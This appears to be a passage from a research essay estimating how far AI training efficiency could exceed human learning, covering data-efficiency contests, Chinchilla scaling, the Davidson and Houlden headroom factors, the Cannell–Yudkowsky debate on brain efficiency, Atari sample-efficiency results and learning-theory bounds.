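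Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how a developer should train a model with unlimited computation but a fixed amount of text, in their case 200 million tokens. Using a bigger model and making more passes through the text helps only up to a point, after which the model memorises the text and gets worse at predicting anything new. They prevented this with a much stronger penalty on large parameter values, about 30 times the usual setting. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions helped further.

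They estimate that with unlimited model size and unlimited averaging, this recipe would match a standard one that had 5.17 times as much data. They extrapolated that figure from fitted curves rather than measuring it on a model they built. They also distilled the averaged group into a single model one-eighth its size, which kept 83% of the benefit of averaging. The extra computation therefore goes mostly into training, and the final model need not take much more computation to run.

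NanoGPT Slowrun, an open contest that the research company Q Labs started in 2026, has since gone further. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text and unlimited computation, and the lowest prediction error on unseen text wins. The first baseline was 2.4 times as data-efficient as a standard recipe. By March 2026, a few weeks later, a group of ten 1.8-billion-parameter models was ten times as data-efficient as the standard recipe.

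A tenfold gain within weeks suggests that hardly anyone had tried very hard before, which is plausible because developers had plenty of text and not enough chips. But the gain covers only one of the four or five OOMs in the gap, and it was achieved at a tiny scale. A single pass of 100 million tokens through 18 billion parameters takes about 1.1e19 FLOP, and the entrants made many passes. For a billion tokens, the Chinchilla rule would suggest a 50-million-parameter model, which takes 3e17 FLOP to train. The data-efficient recipe therefore uses at least 36 times as much computation. It could still help a software-only loop that had run out of good data, but it would use chips that the loop also needs for experiments.

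### Whether the comparison is fair

A common objection is that evolution has already trained the newborn brain. Ajeya Cotra, in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), estimated that all nervous systems over evolutionary history performed around 1e41 FLOP. If that counts as training, humans are about 14 orders of magnitude less efficient than Grok 4, which reverses the gap.

But evolution could not pass on much of what those animals learned. The human genome holds at most about 1e9 bits, by Forethought's count, while Llama 3.1's parameters take up 6.5e12 bits at the usual 16 bits each. A genome is too small to contain a trained brain, but it can contain a learning algorithm, a rough wiring plan and some instincts. That makes evolution more like the years researchers spent inventing the Transformer, which nobody counts as part of a training run. A short genome can still hold very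 valuable information if finding that information took an enormous search. That would be a reason to expect slow progress towards the brain's efficiency, and so a lower returns parameter, but it would not reduce the headroom.

Another objection is that words are a tiny part of what a person takes in. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fibre carries ten bits a second, two eyes deliver about 1.3e16 bits over 30 years of waking life. Llama 3.1's training text comes to about 2.7e14 bits, so by this measure the person received about 50 times as much data as the model.

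Most of those bits are repetitive, though, since one second of a room looks much like the next. People blind from birth receive none of them and still learn to talk, reason and do research. The 2024 BabyLM contest had a track in which models could learn from images as well as text, and no entry in that track beat the organisers' baselines, although the methods may have been the problem. The objection affects only the data gap, because the 1e24 FLOP figure already includes whatever computation the brain spends on seeing, hearing and moving.

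Breadth is harder to account for. A leading model can answer questions about law, medicine, chemistry and dozens of languages, which is far more than any one person knows. Grok 4's training run used as much computation as 500 human lifetimes of learning. If the model could replace 500 different specialists, its training would be about as efficient as theirs.

That overstates the case, because 500 specialists would each have learned to walk, talk and read, while a single system would need to learn those things only once. The models are also worse than the specialists at some things, such as long projects and judging which experiments are worth running. A software-only loop depends on how much training it takes to produce a good AI researcher, and knowing Portuguese contract law adds little to AI research. Some of the breadth is therefore waste that better software could remove, but some probably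 isn't, since developers train on other subjects partly because there isn't enough text about AI research. Nobody has measured how the 2.7 OOMs divide between useful breadth and inefficiency, so the gap in a narrow skill could be anywhere from much smaller than 2.7 OOMs to larger.

The ceiling also depends on the hardware. Carlsmith assumes that the computer has enough memory, and can move data fast enough, to keep its arithmetic units busy. An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 1e15 FLOP per second, which matches his central figure for the brain, but it has only 80 gigabytes of memory. Storing 1e14 synapses at one byte each would take 1,250 such chips. Most of their arithmetic capacity would sit idle unless many copies of the system shared the same stored connections. An algorithm that works well in a brain might therefore lose some of its advantage on AI developers' hardware.

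Even a perfect copy of the human learning algorithm would need something to learn from. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Transformer that much of what AI researchers know exists only in their heads or depends on studies that nobody has run yet. He thinks this would lengthen an AI takeoff by several years. Tom Davidson of Forethought replies that an efficient learner could pick up most of what it needs in digital environments and apply the underlying ability to new fields, as people do when they change jobs.

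They disagree mainly about how fast AI could reach human efficiency, since Davidson's argument also relies on the human example. But a person who becomes a good researcher by 30 has had years of feedback from colleagues and failed experiments. If AI systems can get that kind of experience only at the speed of real experiments, part of the gap will remain no matter how many chips are used.

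## Estimating how far a learning algorithm could exceed the brain

Learning algorithms more efficient than the brain's might exist. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate that software could become 4 to 10 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more efficient than human learning before reaching its limit. That is more than half of their estimated total headroom of 6 to 16 OOMs. The evidence for this part is much weaker than the evidence that software could match human learning, because nobody has observed a general learner more efficient than a person.

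### The seven factors

Davidson and Houlden list three ways to improve the data a brain learns from and four ways to improve how it learns.

| Improvement | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More data | 10 to 100,000x | A person has only about 1e9 seconds of experience with which to train about 1e14 synapses |
| More relevant data | 3 to 10x | An AI researcher spends at most 8 hours a day, and probably far less, learning things that help with AI research |
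| Better data | 3 to 300x | Good teachers speed up learning, and AI could write better material still, including examples of superhuman work |
| No biological constraints | 3 to 100x | Signals cross the brain slowly, neurons cannot share weights, and each synapse adjusts only to what happens near it |
| Human variation | 3 to 10x | Some people learn much better than others, and combining the best mutations might go much further |
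| Better learning rules | 3 to 30x | Evolution searches blindly, and the genome can hold only a fairly simple algorithm |
| Coordination | 3 to 10x | Copies of an AI system could exchange their internal states directly instead of using language |

Sharing weights means using the same stored numbers in many places. An image network can learn just once how to detect edges and then look for them everywhere in the picture, while a brain has to learn this separately for each part of the visual field.

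Two of the smaller ranges come from simple calculations. An AI system could study relevant material for 24 hours a day instead of 8, which gives the 3x at the low end of the second row's range. For human variation, Davidson and Houlden estimate that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning would add about 30 IQ points. An extra 100 points would therefore take a little over three doublings, or 10x. But fewer than one person in ten billion would have an IQ 100 points above the average, so nobody can check whether the relationship holds at that level.

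The ranges for biological constraints and learning rules are closer to pure guesses, and Davidson and Houlden say that both gains could exceed their upper estimates. Their example of poor design in evolved bodies is a giraffe nerve that runs down the neck and back up, ending close to where it began. But AI chips also have constraints, such as slow access to memory. The brain's hardware and software also evolved together, and designing both together is not possible in a software-only loop.

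The low ends of the seven ranges multiply to about 7,300, or 3.9 OOMs, and the high ends to 9e13, or 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 looked extremely high and that they had probably counted some gains twice, so they cut the top to 10, though they didn't calculate that figure.

Some of the factors clearly overlap. Adjusting the whole network at once counts as both removing a biological constraint and improving the learning rule. Someone who spent all day on relevant material would get more data about it, which is part of what the first factor supplies. The genes that make some people quicker presumably work through better learning rules or bigger brains. Coordination fits the list poorly for a different reason, because it makes a team of trained systems more productive without reducing the compute needed to train any one of them.

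Multiplying the high ends also assumes that every factor takes its largest value at once. Suppose instead that the factors are independent and that each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale. The total would then be between 6.6 and 11.2 OOMs nine times out of ten. This gives another reason to lower the top, but it would raise the bottom too, and Davidson and Houlden left the bottom at 4. (The ranges are guesses by people who may share the same mistakes, so independence is a generous assumption.)

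### The undertrained brain

The first factor accounts for up to 5 of the 14 OOMs and is the only one that comes from a fitted formula. By the usual reading of the Chinchilla paper, a developer should train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. If each of the brain's 1e14 synapses counts as a parameter, the brain should get 2e15 data points, which would take 63 million years at one per second.

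The Chinchilla paper's formula for a model's loss, with N parameters and D tokens of training data, is

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

No model can remove the first term. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little data. For N = 1e14 and D = 1e9, the second term is 0.007 and the third is 1.24, so nearly all of the removable error comes from the shortage of data.

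A much smaller model could reach the same loss by training on somewhat more data. The combination that needs the least compute is about 250 million parameters and 8.4 billion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, this takes 1.3e19 FLOP. The brain-sized model takes 6e23, about 47,000 times as much, or 4.7 OOMs more. Davidson and Houlden had read a gain of more than 5 OOMs off a chart, and Tamay Besiroglu got 4.5 by writing code to calculate it properly.

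This can't be literally true of brains. If it were, 1.3e19 FLOP would be enough to train a model that matched a human, but OpenAI used more than a million times that to train GPT-4. The brain must get far more out of its experience than a Transformer would. Davidson and Houlden accept that the brain may follow a completely different scaling law. Their argument depends only on the weaker claim that brains also have far too many synapses for the amount of data they get.

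Whether they do depends on how much data a second of experience provides. It could be worth more than one token because a second contains more information than a word fragment, or because the brain learns more from the same information. The Chinchilla formula gives these gains for different values:

| Tokens that one second of experience is worth | Lifetime data, in tokens | Gain from a better balance, in OOMs |
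|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1e9 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 1e10 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 1e12 | 2.3 |
| 100,000 | 1e14 | 0.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1e15 | 0.4 |

As the comparison with Llama 3.1 showed, people learn from 4 to 5 OOMs less text than leading models. If that is because the brain learns 10,000 to 100,000 times as much from each item, a better balance would gain only 0.9 to 1.6 OOMs, or about 8x to 40x. This overlaps only the low end of the 10x to 100,000x range.

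Jacob Cannell, an engineer who argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is close to the best possible design, estimates in bits how much data the brain receives. He assumes about five glances or words a second and about 100,000 bits per glance after compression, which comes to 1e15 bits over a lifetime. The brain's synapses store about the same amount, at roughly 5 bits for each of 2e14 synapses, so by this count the brain isn't short of data. Cannell thinks the match between the two figures is probably not a coincidence.

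But equal numbers of bits don't prove that parameters and data are well balanced. By Cannell's own figures, GPT-3 also had about 1e12 bits of parameters and 1e12 bits of training text. At 20 tokens per parameter, it should have had about nine times as much text. A bit of a visual scene may also be less useful than a bit of text.

A stronger objection is that, under the formula, having a thousand times fewer synapses and the same experience would raise the removable loss by only about 5%. Davidson and Houlden explain the imbalance between synapses and data by noting that organisms don't live for thousands of years. That explains why people don't get more data, but not why they have so many synapses. By Cannell's figures, brain tissue uses ten times as much power for its size as the rest of the body, so evolution should have favoured any animal that could lose 99.9% of its synapses and still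 learn almost as well. Human ancestors instead evolved brains three times larger than expected for a primate.

The extra synapses therefore probably help. A learner with little data has good reason to use a larger network than the Chinchilla rule recommends, as the leading entrants in NanoGPT Slowrun did. A developer with plenty of data could avoid some of that extra compute, so the factor is unlikely to be zero, but the 4.5 OOM figure is best read as an upper estimate.

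The figure also measures downward headroom, because it compares the computation needed to reach the same loss. Davidson and Houlden add it to a total that they interpret as upward headroom, but the two measures differ little in this case. A brain would need about 5 OOMs more computation to match a well-balanced model that used the brain's present computation, assuming that the brain's synapses and experience grew in proportion.

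### Energy limits and learning limits

If Cannell is right that the brain's software is near-optimal too, the room for improvement is little more than the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude between AI training and human learning. But much of his argument concerns energy, and we can't infer from limits on energy how efficiently a system can learn.

Cannell applies Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy for erasing a bit, to the brain's wiring. He estimates that sending the brain's signals reliably takes about 1 watt and that the arithmetic at the synapses takes another 0.1 to 1 watt. A brain runs on about 10 watts, so he concludes that it is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for a computer of its size.

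Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell replies that a millionfold improvement would leave only about one electronvolt for each signal crossing a synapse, which is too little for reliable computation on ordinary hardware. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits, could in theory use less energy, so part of the disagreement is about which kind of computer to compare with the brain.

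How close the brain comes to the minimum energy per operation doesn't matter for a software-only loop. Landauer's principle limits how many operations a computer can perform with a given amount of energy, but not how many operations it takes to learn French. An LSTM and a Transformer running on the same chip use about the same energy per operation, yet the Transformer can reach the same loss with hundreds of times fewer operations. Even if a brain used the least possible energy for every signal, it could still be sending a thousand times more signals than it needs to.

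*Brain Efficiency* covers circuits and data as well as energy, but Cannell excludes, in a footnote, the efficiency of the thinking methods people learn. Overall, he claims only that the brain is about as efficient as a conventional learning machine can be with 10 watts of power, limited cooling and about 10 billion steps of experience. An AI developer has none of those limits, so even if he is right, more data, the biggest of Davidson and Houlden's factors, could still bring a large gain.

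### Whether evolution has already found the best algorithm

On software, Cannell argues that evolution and AI researchers have arrived at similar solutions. Large brains evolved separately in primates, whales and elephants, each time alongside long lifespans. The first layers of neural networks trained on natural images learn to detect much the same features as the brain's first visual area. Networks with brain-like constraints also develop specialised regions and two separate processing streams, as brains do. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell concludes that there is unlikely to be a design many OOMs better that researchers could suddenly find.

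The match in early vision is good evidence that those circuits are near-optimal, because it also has a mathematical explanation. Natural images have simple statistical regularities, and the features that both systems learn encode them efficiently. No comparable explanation exists for planning a research project. Evolution has also had hundreds of millions of years to improve vision, whereas the software for general intelligence is much newer. Yudkowsky points out that neurons are far older than this software, and he doubts that it is even 1% efficient. If he is right, the ceiling is more than 2 OOMs above the brain.

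The searches by evolution and by AI researchers were not independent, either. Researchers took the idea of neural networks from the brain, and chip companies then built hardware to run them, which made other approaches less competitive. So the fact that both searches led to neural networks doesn't show that no better approach exists.

People also differ enormously in how well they learn mathematics or science, although their brains use similar amounts of energy. If every brain were close to the limit for these subjects, no one could be much better than average. Differences in experience explain part of this variation. Some changes that make a better scientist may also have drawbacks, such as a longer childhood, that reduced our ancestors' reproductive success but would not matter to AI developers.

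Brains may also be too slow for some good algorithms. Each processing step in the brain takes about 10 milliseconds, so the brain can take only a few dozen steps in a row when it recognises an object in a fraction of a second. Yudkowsky argues that a designer who can run a billion operations per second one after another should be able to build intelligence with fewer operations in total. Cannell replies that a purely serial computer wastes nearly all of its circuits, and that successful AI systems are highly parallel and take even fewer steps in a row than the brain.

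That is a good argument against purely serial machines, but a chip can do many operations at once and still run millions of these parallel steps one after another. A Transformer is shallow only within a single pass. When it writes out a long chain of reasoning, it makes thousands of passes, each building on the last. Nobody has shown how much computation such long sequences of steps could save in learning.

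Cannell also gives an example from video games. Each new generation of hardware let programmers run new kinds of games, and within a few years they had found most of what the hardware could do. No engineer will ever run a modern game engine on a 1970s Atari console. The example is a fair illustration of why ceilings exist, but language modelling hasn't followed the same pattern. Its training efficiency rose by a factor of thousands over a decade, although part of that gain depended on larger scale.

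Cannell is arguing against a sudden jump of many orders of magnitude within days or weeks, as the post's title indicates. He expects software to keep improving gradually, so his evidence is better suited to predicting the speed of a software-only loop than its final limit.

### Machines that learn from little experience

If AI systems can already learn some tasks from less experience than people need, the brain isn't the most data-efficient learner for every task. Image recognition may be one such task. Cannell estimates that a person sees about a billion images by age 32, while researchers train networks on ImageNet, a standard set of about a million labelled photographs. By 2021, the best networks included the right label in their top five guesses about 99% of the time, compared with 95% for trained humans. With only about 100 labels per category, the best networks matched a human expert.

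The comparison isn't quite fair to the human, who also uses those billion images to learn about depth, motion and how objects behave. But Cannell notes that the networks benefit from sharing weights, which is hard or impossible for a brain. This is direct evidence for one of the biological constraints in Davidson and Houlden's table, though it doesn't show whether removing that constraint would give a 3x or a 100x gain.

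Board games are a worse example than they seem. Cannell estimates that AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, matched human champions at Go after about 40,000 games, as many as a professional plays in ten years. He appears to have made an arithmetic error. He counts 100,000 updates of 4,000 positions each as 4 million positions, but they come to 400 million, or about 4 million games. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) puts AlphaZero's training at 21 million games, which would take a person 11,500 years at five games a day.

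The clearest results come from old Atari video games. The Atari 100k benchmark gives a system 100,000 steps of play in each of 26 games, or about two hours per game. Researchers score each result as

(system's score − random play) / (human's score − random play)

so 100% matches the human. Ye and colleagues built a system called EfficientZero that averaged 194%, with a median of 109%. It was the first to beat the human average with so little play. DQN, a well-known earlier system, averaged 220% but used 500 times as much experience.

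EfficientZero is a modified version of MuZero, which learns to predict how a game will develop and plans by searching through imagined moves. Ye and colleagues made three changes. They trained the system to match its prediction of the next screen to the screen that followed, which gave it much more to learn from than the score alone. They had it predict the total reward over the next several moves instead of exactly when each reward would come. And when it reused old experience, they had it recalculate what its current strategy would achieve from there.

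Unmodified MuZero averaged 56% with the same two hours of play. EfficientZero's changes more than tripled that, and removing only the first change cut EfficientZero's average to 88%. Better algorithms can therefore learn far more from a fixed amount of data.

EfficientZero's scores varied widely between games. It beat the human in 14 of the 26. In Breakout, it scored more than 1,400%, and without that game its average would have been about 145%. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it scored about 2%, and in Private Eye, a detective game, it did barely better than random play. The benchmark also leaves out the games that require the most exploration or memory, so a wider selection would probably have favoured the human.

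The human standard is also below the best that people can do. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) uses fixed scores that earlier researchers reported for professional players, who had about two hours to get used to each game. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) cites a finding that people can learn to play acceptably within minutes, but they already know what a ball or a ladder is, while the AI system starts with no knowledge.

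Of the later systems, only EfficientZero V2 has improved much on EfficientZero. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (July 2025) named V2 as the record holder and listed averages of 33% to 146% for eight other systems. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports an average of 93% for a new method that doesn't plan. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) describes one model that plays all the games and averages 110%. This is a different kind of progress, since most of the others train a new network for each game.

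Extra computation can sometimes make up for limited experience. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, trained five networks together and averaged their estimates of how good each move was. The average score, excluding the best and worst quarters of the results, rose from 84% to 96% of the human score, but training took eight times as much computing time. Training a single network about five times larger took fourteen times as much computing time and lowered the score to 72%. On fixed hardware, using eight times the computation for a modest improvement would not be worthwhile unless experience were very scarce.

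These systems don't necessarily use more computation than a person, though. At 1e15 FLOP per second, a brain performs about 7e18 FLOP in two hours. Training the *Mixture-of-World Models* system took about 3.5 hours per game on consumer graphics cards that can each perform around 1e14 FLOP per second. At that rate, each card would perform about 1e18 FLOP per game.

The Atari results show that specialised learners can train more efficiently than the brain on some narrow tasks, but we can't use them to estimate how far a general learner could exceed it. A brain is far larger than it needs to be for playing Breakout. Cannell makes the same point about Go in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. The rules of Go are so simple that a small, fast network can learn everything useful about the game, and most of a brain's capacity goes to waste. A small network would lose this advantage in AI research,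 which draws on language, mathematics, programming and judgement about other people's work.

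## Applying bounds from learning theory and information theory

A mathematically proven lower bound could in principle limit the headroom without any assumptions about the brain. Such a bound would show that no algorithm, including those nobody has invented, can do a task with less than some amount of a resource. If training an AI researcher took 1e28 FLOP and someone proved that no method could do it with less than 1e20, downward headroom would be at most 8 orders of magnitude (OOMs).

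Nobody has proved a useful bound from learning theory or information theory on the computation needed to train an AI system. Existing bounds limit other quantities, such as the number of training examples, the prediction error or the number of parameters. Converting them into FLOP requires extra assumptions, and the result usually depends more on those assumptions than on the theorem.

### How many examples a learner needs

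In the standard theory of learning from examples, known as PAC learning (for "probably approximately correct"), a learner sees random examples with correct labels and must then label new ones. Its error rate must be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of examples it needs depends on how flexible the set of possible rules is. Theorists measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, d, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For rules that add up 1,000 weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, d is 1,001.

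Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, gives the known lower bound, which holds for ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/100:

examples needed ≥ the larger of (d − 1) / (32ε) and ((1 − ε) / ε) × ln(1/δ)

With d = 1,001 and both ε and δ at 1%, the two expressions come to 3,125 and 456. So no algorithm can guarantee 99% accuracy from fewer than 3,125 examples.

The guarantee has to cover the worst case, so the proof constructs a very bad one. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) uses one common point and, in this example, 1,000 rare ones that together make up 4% of the data. Each rare point's label is unrelated to the others, so a learner can only guess the labels of rare points it hasn't seen, and half its guesses will be wrong. To get its error rate down to 1%, it must see at least 500 of the rare points. Because the draws are random, some repeat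 rare points already seen, and it takes about 693 rare draws to see 500 different ones. Only one draw in 25 is a rare point, so the learner needs about 17,300 draws in all.

Hanneke also showed that a learner can get within a constant factor of the lower bound by taking a majority vote among classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the data. The best earlier guarantees for simple methods were worse by a factor that grows like ln(1/ε), which is about 4.6 when the error rate ε is 1%. When the labels are noisy, choosing the rule with the fewest training errors is optimal to within a constant factor, according to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026). So for the worst possible data, better algorithms can reduce the number of training examples needed by very little.

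Real data are much easier to learn from than this. If the brain's 1e14 synapses gave it a VC dimension of 1e14, the formula would require 3e14 labelled examples for 1% error, or about ten million years at one per second. People learn faster than that because knowing the label of one thing usually helps them predict the labels of others.

### Why no-free-lunch theorems bind so little

The computer scientist David Wolpert proved a no-free-lunch theorem in 1996, showing that every learner gets exactly 50% of unseen yes-or-no labels right, on average over all possible labellings. Suppose a learner has seen the labels of nine points and must predict the tenth. For every labelling in which the tenth label is "yes", there is another that agrees on the first nine and has "no". If all labellings are equally likely, the first nine labels carry no information about the tenth. No change to the learning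 software could then raise its average accuracy, since any gain on some problems would come with an equal loss on others.

But nearly all of those labellings have no pattern. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make this precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. The chance that some program could shorten a random string by 20 bits or more is below one in 500,000. Real datasets can be compressed far more than that. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of standard datasets, and even after counting the size of the network, they could reject with extremely high confidence the idea that the labels were random.

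They also found that different kinds of real data have structure in common. They converted tables about subjects such as airline delays into images, and networks designed for photographs still learned to predict the labels. GPT-3, and even untrained language models, favoured simple sequences over complicated ones. One learner can therefore do well on many real problems, and the theorem doesn't limit how well it can do on them.

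*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) tries to use results of this kind to derive limits on self-improving AI. It starts from theorems in which the avoidable error falls no faster than N^(−r), where N is the number of examples and r depends on the smoothness and dimension of whatever the system is learning. But nobody knows r for the tasks that matter. For a function of 40 variables known only to change gradually, the standard value of r for squared error is 1/21, so halving the error takes 2^21, or about two million, times as many examples.

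In the Chinchilla formula for language models, halving the error that comes from limited data takes only 12 times as many tokens. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but a limit that ignores the structure of text could clearly be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

### The loss that no model can remove

A general identity explains why the Chinchilla formula has a constant term, 1.69, that never goes away. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, give it in this form:

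average loss = entropy of the source + divergence of the model from the source

The entropy is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows exactly how the source produces text. After "I'd like a cup of", the next word could be "tea" or "coffee", and no algorithm can always tell which. The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero only when they match exactly.

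For a model with as many parameters and training tokens as Llama 3.1, the formula gives a loss of about 1.82, of which only 0.13 is removable. Under the same formula, each halving of the removable part takes about 90 times as much computation, or about 2 OOMs, for a model that balances parameters and data well. The loss can keep falling toward the floor without reaching it, so the floor puts no limit on upward headroom, even though the removable part is small.

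The remaining 0.13 may also matter a lot. Difficult proofs make up a tiny share of all text, so learning to complete them would hardly change a model's average loss.

The floor also doesn't limit downward headroom, because we can't infer from it how much computation a model needs to reach a loss of 1.82. The 1.69 figure comes from a curve fitted to one kind of model, not from a direct measurement of the entropy of text. Some of the text that a Transformer can't predict may be predictable by other means.

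### The ideal predictor

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is an idealised way of learning any pattern that a computer could produce. The predictor considers every program that could have generated the data so far and weights each by 2^(−length), where length is measured in bits, so shorter programs count for more. It then predicts the next symbol by a weighted vote. A program that makes a definite prediction is dropped as soon as that prediction is wrong.

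If the source involves no chance, the total error has a simple limit, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives as

sum over all steps of (1 − probability given to the actual next symbol) ≤ K × ln 2

where K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the sequence. The true program starts with a weight of 2^(−K) and never loses any of it. The probabilities that the predictor gives to the actual symbols, multiplied together, therefore can't fall below 2^(−K). Each bad prediction uses up part of this allowance, and eventually there is too little left for many more.

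Suppose a 10,000-bit program, about the size of half a page of text, generates the sequence. The total error is then at most about 6,900, however long the sequence continues. Solomonoff later proved a similar result for sources that involve chance. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* explains that this result uses the complexity of the source to limit the total squared difference between his predictor's probabilities and the true ones.

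Nobody knows the complexity of the process that produces human text. If it were a billion bits, the predictor's total squared error could not exceed about 700 million, however much text it read. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion tokens. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the bound doesn't limit how late the errors can occur. Still, an ideal learner might need thousands of times less data than current models.

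*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) notes that this predictor and Kolmogorov complexity are both incomputable. Some programs run forever without producing any output, and no general procedure can identify them all. Limiting the programs' length and running time would solve that problem, but there are about 1e301 programs of 1,000 bits, far too many to try.

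A neural network might approximate the predictor with little compute, and researchers have trained networks on the output of randomly generated programs to do this. Li and Teng studied how much of Solomonoff's guarantee an approximation keeps when its excess average loss is η. The extra prediction error, averaged over all sources with Solomonoff's weights, is at most of order η. But for a single source of complexity K, it can be of order η × 2^K, which is about 1e12 if η is a thousandth of a bit and K is only 50 bits.

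The bad case starts with an opening sequence that is very unlikely in general but certain to occur in one particular source. Replacing the predictions that follow it with coin flips hardly changes the average loss but makes the predictor useless for that source. Real training won't necessarily produce such a predictor, but a low average loss can't rule it out. New research problems are also rare in training data, so a model could have a low average loss and still do badly on them.

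### What feasible computation can learn

Data can contain a pattern that no practical learner could find. A pseudorandom generator turns a short secret number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. If the seed has 256 bits and the generator is a program of a few thousand bits, the sequence has a complexity of only a few thousand bits. Solomonoff's predictor would soon predict it almost perfectly, but a learner that had to search for the seed would face about 1e77 possibilities.

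In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use such generators to argue that the amount of structure in data depends on how much computation the learner has. (Cryptographers believe that strong generators exist but haven't proved it.) A bound on data alone can therefore greatly overstate the achievable software efficiency, since a method that needs very few examples may need an impossible amount of computation to use them.

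Limited computation also means that ceilings based on available data are sometimes too low. Synthetic data can teach a learner with limited computation something new, even though in classical information theory, processing data can't add information to it. AlphaZero, for example, learned to play at a superhuman level from the rules of the game, without studying human games. A learner with unlimited computation could deduce every good strategy from the rules, but AlphaZero had to discover strategies by playing. A shortage of human text therefore doesn't by itself limit what AI systems can learn.

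In many statistical problems, the data can contain enough information to find a hidden pattern that fast algorithms apparently can't find. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (2026) lists several of these problems, including the planted clique problem. In an example with a million people, any two know each other with probability one half, and someone secretly picks a group and introduces all its members to one another. By chance alone, no group of mutual acquaintances would normally be larger than about 40, so a hidden group of 50 could in principle be identified. But there are more than 1e235 possible groups of 50 to check, and the known fast methods work only if the hidden group has roughly 1,000 members.

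Whether faster algorithms exist for these problems is an open question. Researchers often predict where fast algorithms will fail by checking whether simple polynomial formulas can solve the problem, an approach known as the low-degree method. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, surveys the method and discusses how far its predictions count as evidence that a problem is inherently hard. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) disproves a leading conjecture behind such predictions, and *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* gives a problem for which the method fails. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) acknowledges the counterexamples to the conjecture but still calls the method highly valuable. The method doesn't provide the kind of proof that would set a ceiling on software efficiency.

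Learning to do AI research is feasible, because people manage it with something like 1e24 FLOP. Hardness results could only limit how far below that figure an algorithm could go.

### The ImageNet calculation

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, contains an attempt to calculate the ceiling from a theorem. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, had studied how many parameters a model needs to fit its training data smoothly. A smooth model is one whose output changes only a little when its input changes a little. In general, about n parameters are enough to fit n training points. Bubeck and Sellke proved that fitting them smoothly takes about n × d, where d is now the number of dimensions of the data, not the VC dimension. For a model with p parameters,

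steepest slope ≥ roughly √(nd / p)

if one leaves out logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely the model fits the data.

The proof assumes that the labels are partly random. In many dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, so it is unlikely to match random labels by chance. For n points in d dimensions, the probability of a match is at most about e^(−nd/slope²). A family of models with p parameters contains roughly e^p that differ enough to matter, so p must be at least about nd/slope² for any of them to fit.

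*GATE* applies this to the ImageNet photographs. It sets n to 1,000, the number of categories, and d to 40, an estimate of how many dimensions the images really vary in. The model would then need 40,000 parameters.

For the amount of data, *GATE* starts with a picture of 500 by 500 pixels, which divides into about 4,000 patches of 8 by 8. It assumes that better algorithms could reduce these to 400 tokens per image. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training takes

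6 × (1,000 × 40) × (1,000 × 400) = 9.6e10, or about 1e11 FLOP

ViT-Huge/14, an image model that chooses the correct category 89% of the time, took 4e21 FLOP to train. *GATE* concludes that the same result was possible with about 10 orders of magnitude less compute. It describes its arguments about the ceiling on efficiency gains as very rough, and it finally adopts a much lower ceiling than this estimate suggests.

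However, n in the theorem is the number of training points, not the number of categories. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, also defines it as the number of samples. The difference is large because n enters the calculation twice, once for the parameters and once for the data. ImageNet's standard training set has about 1.28 million images, which gives

6 × (1.28 million × 40) × (1.28 million × 400) = 1.6e17 FLOP

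That is 4.4 OOMs below the computation used for ViT-Huge/14, so correcting n removes more than 6 of the 10 OOMs.

Experiments on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, also show that n in the law should be the number of images, not the number of categories. Bubeck and Sellke discuss networks that other researchers had trained to resist small changes to the image. These networks began to work at around 200,000 parameters and kept improving up to about 3 million. If n is the number of images and there are 15 to 150 effective dimensions, the law predicts 1 to 10 million parameters, which is reasonably close. If n were the number of categories, which is ten, it would predict 150 to 1,500 parameters.

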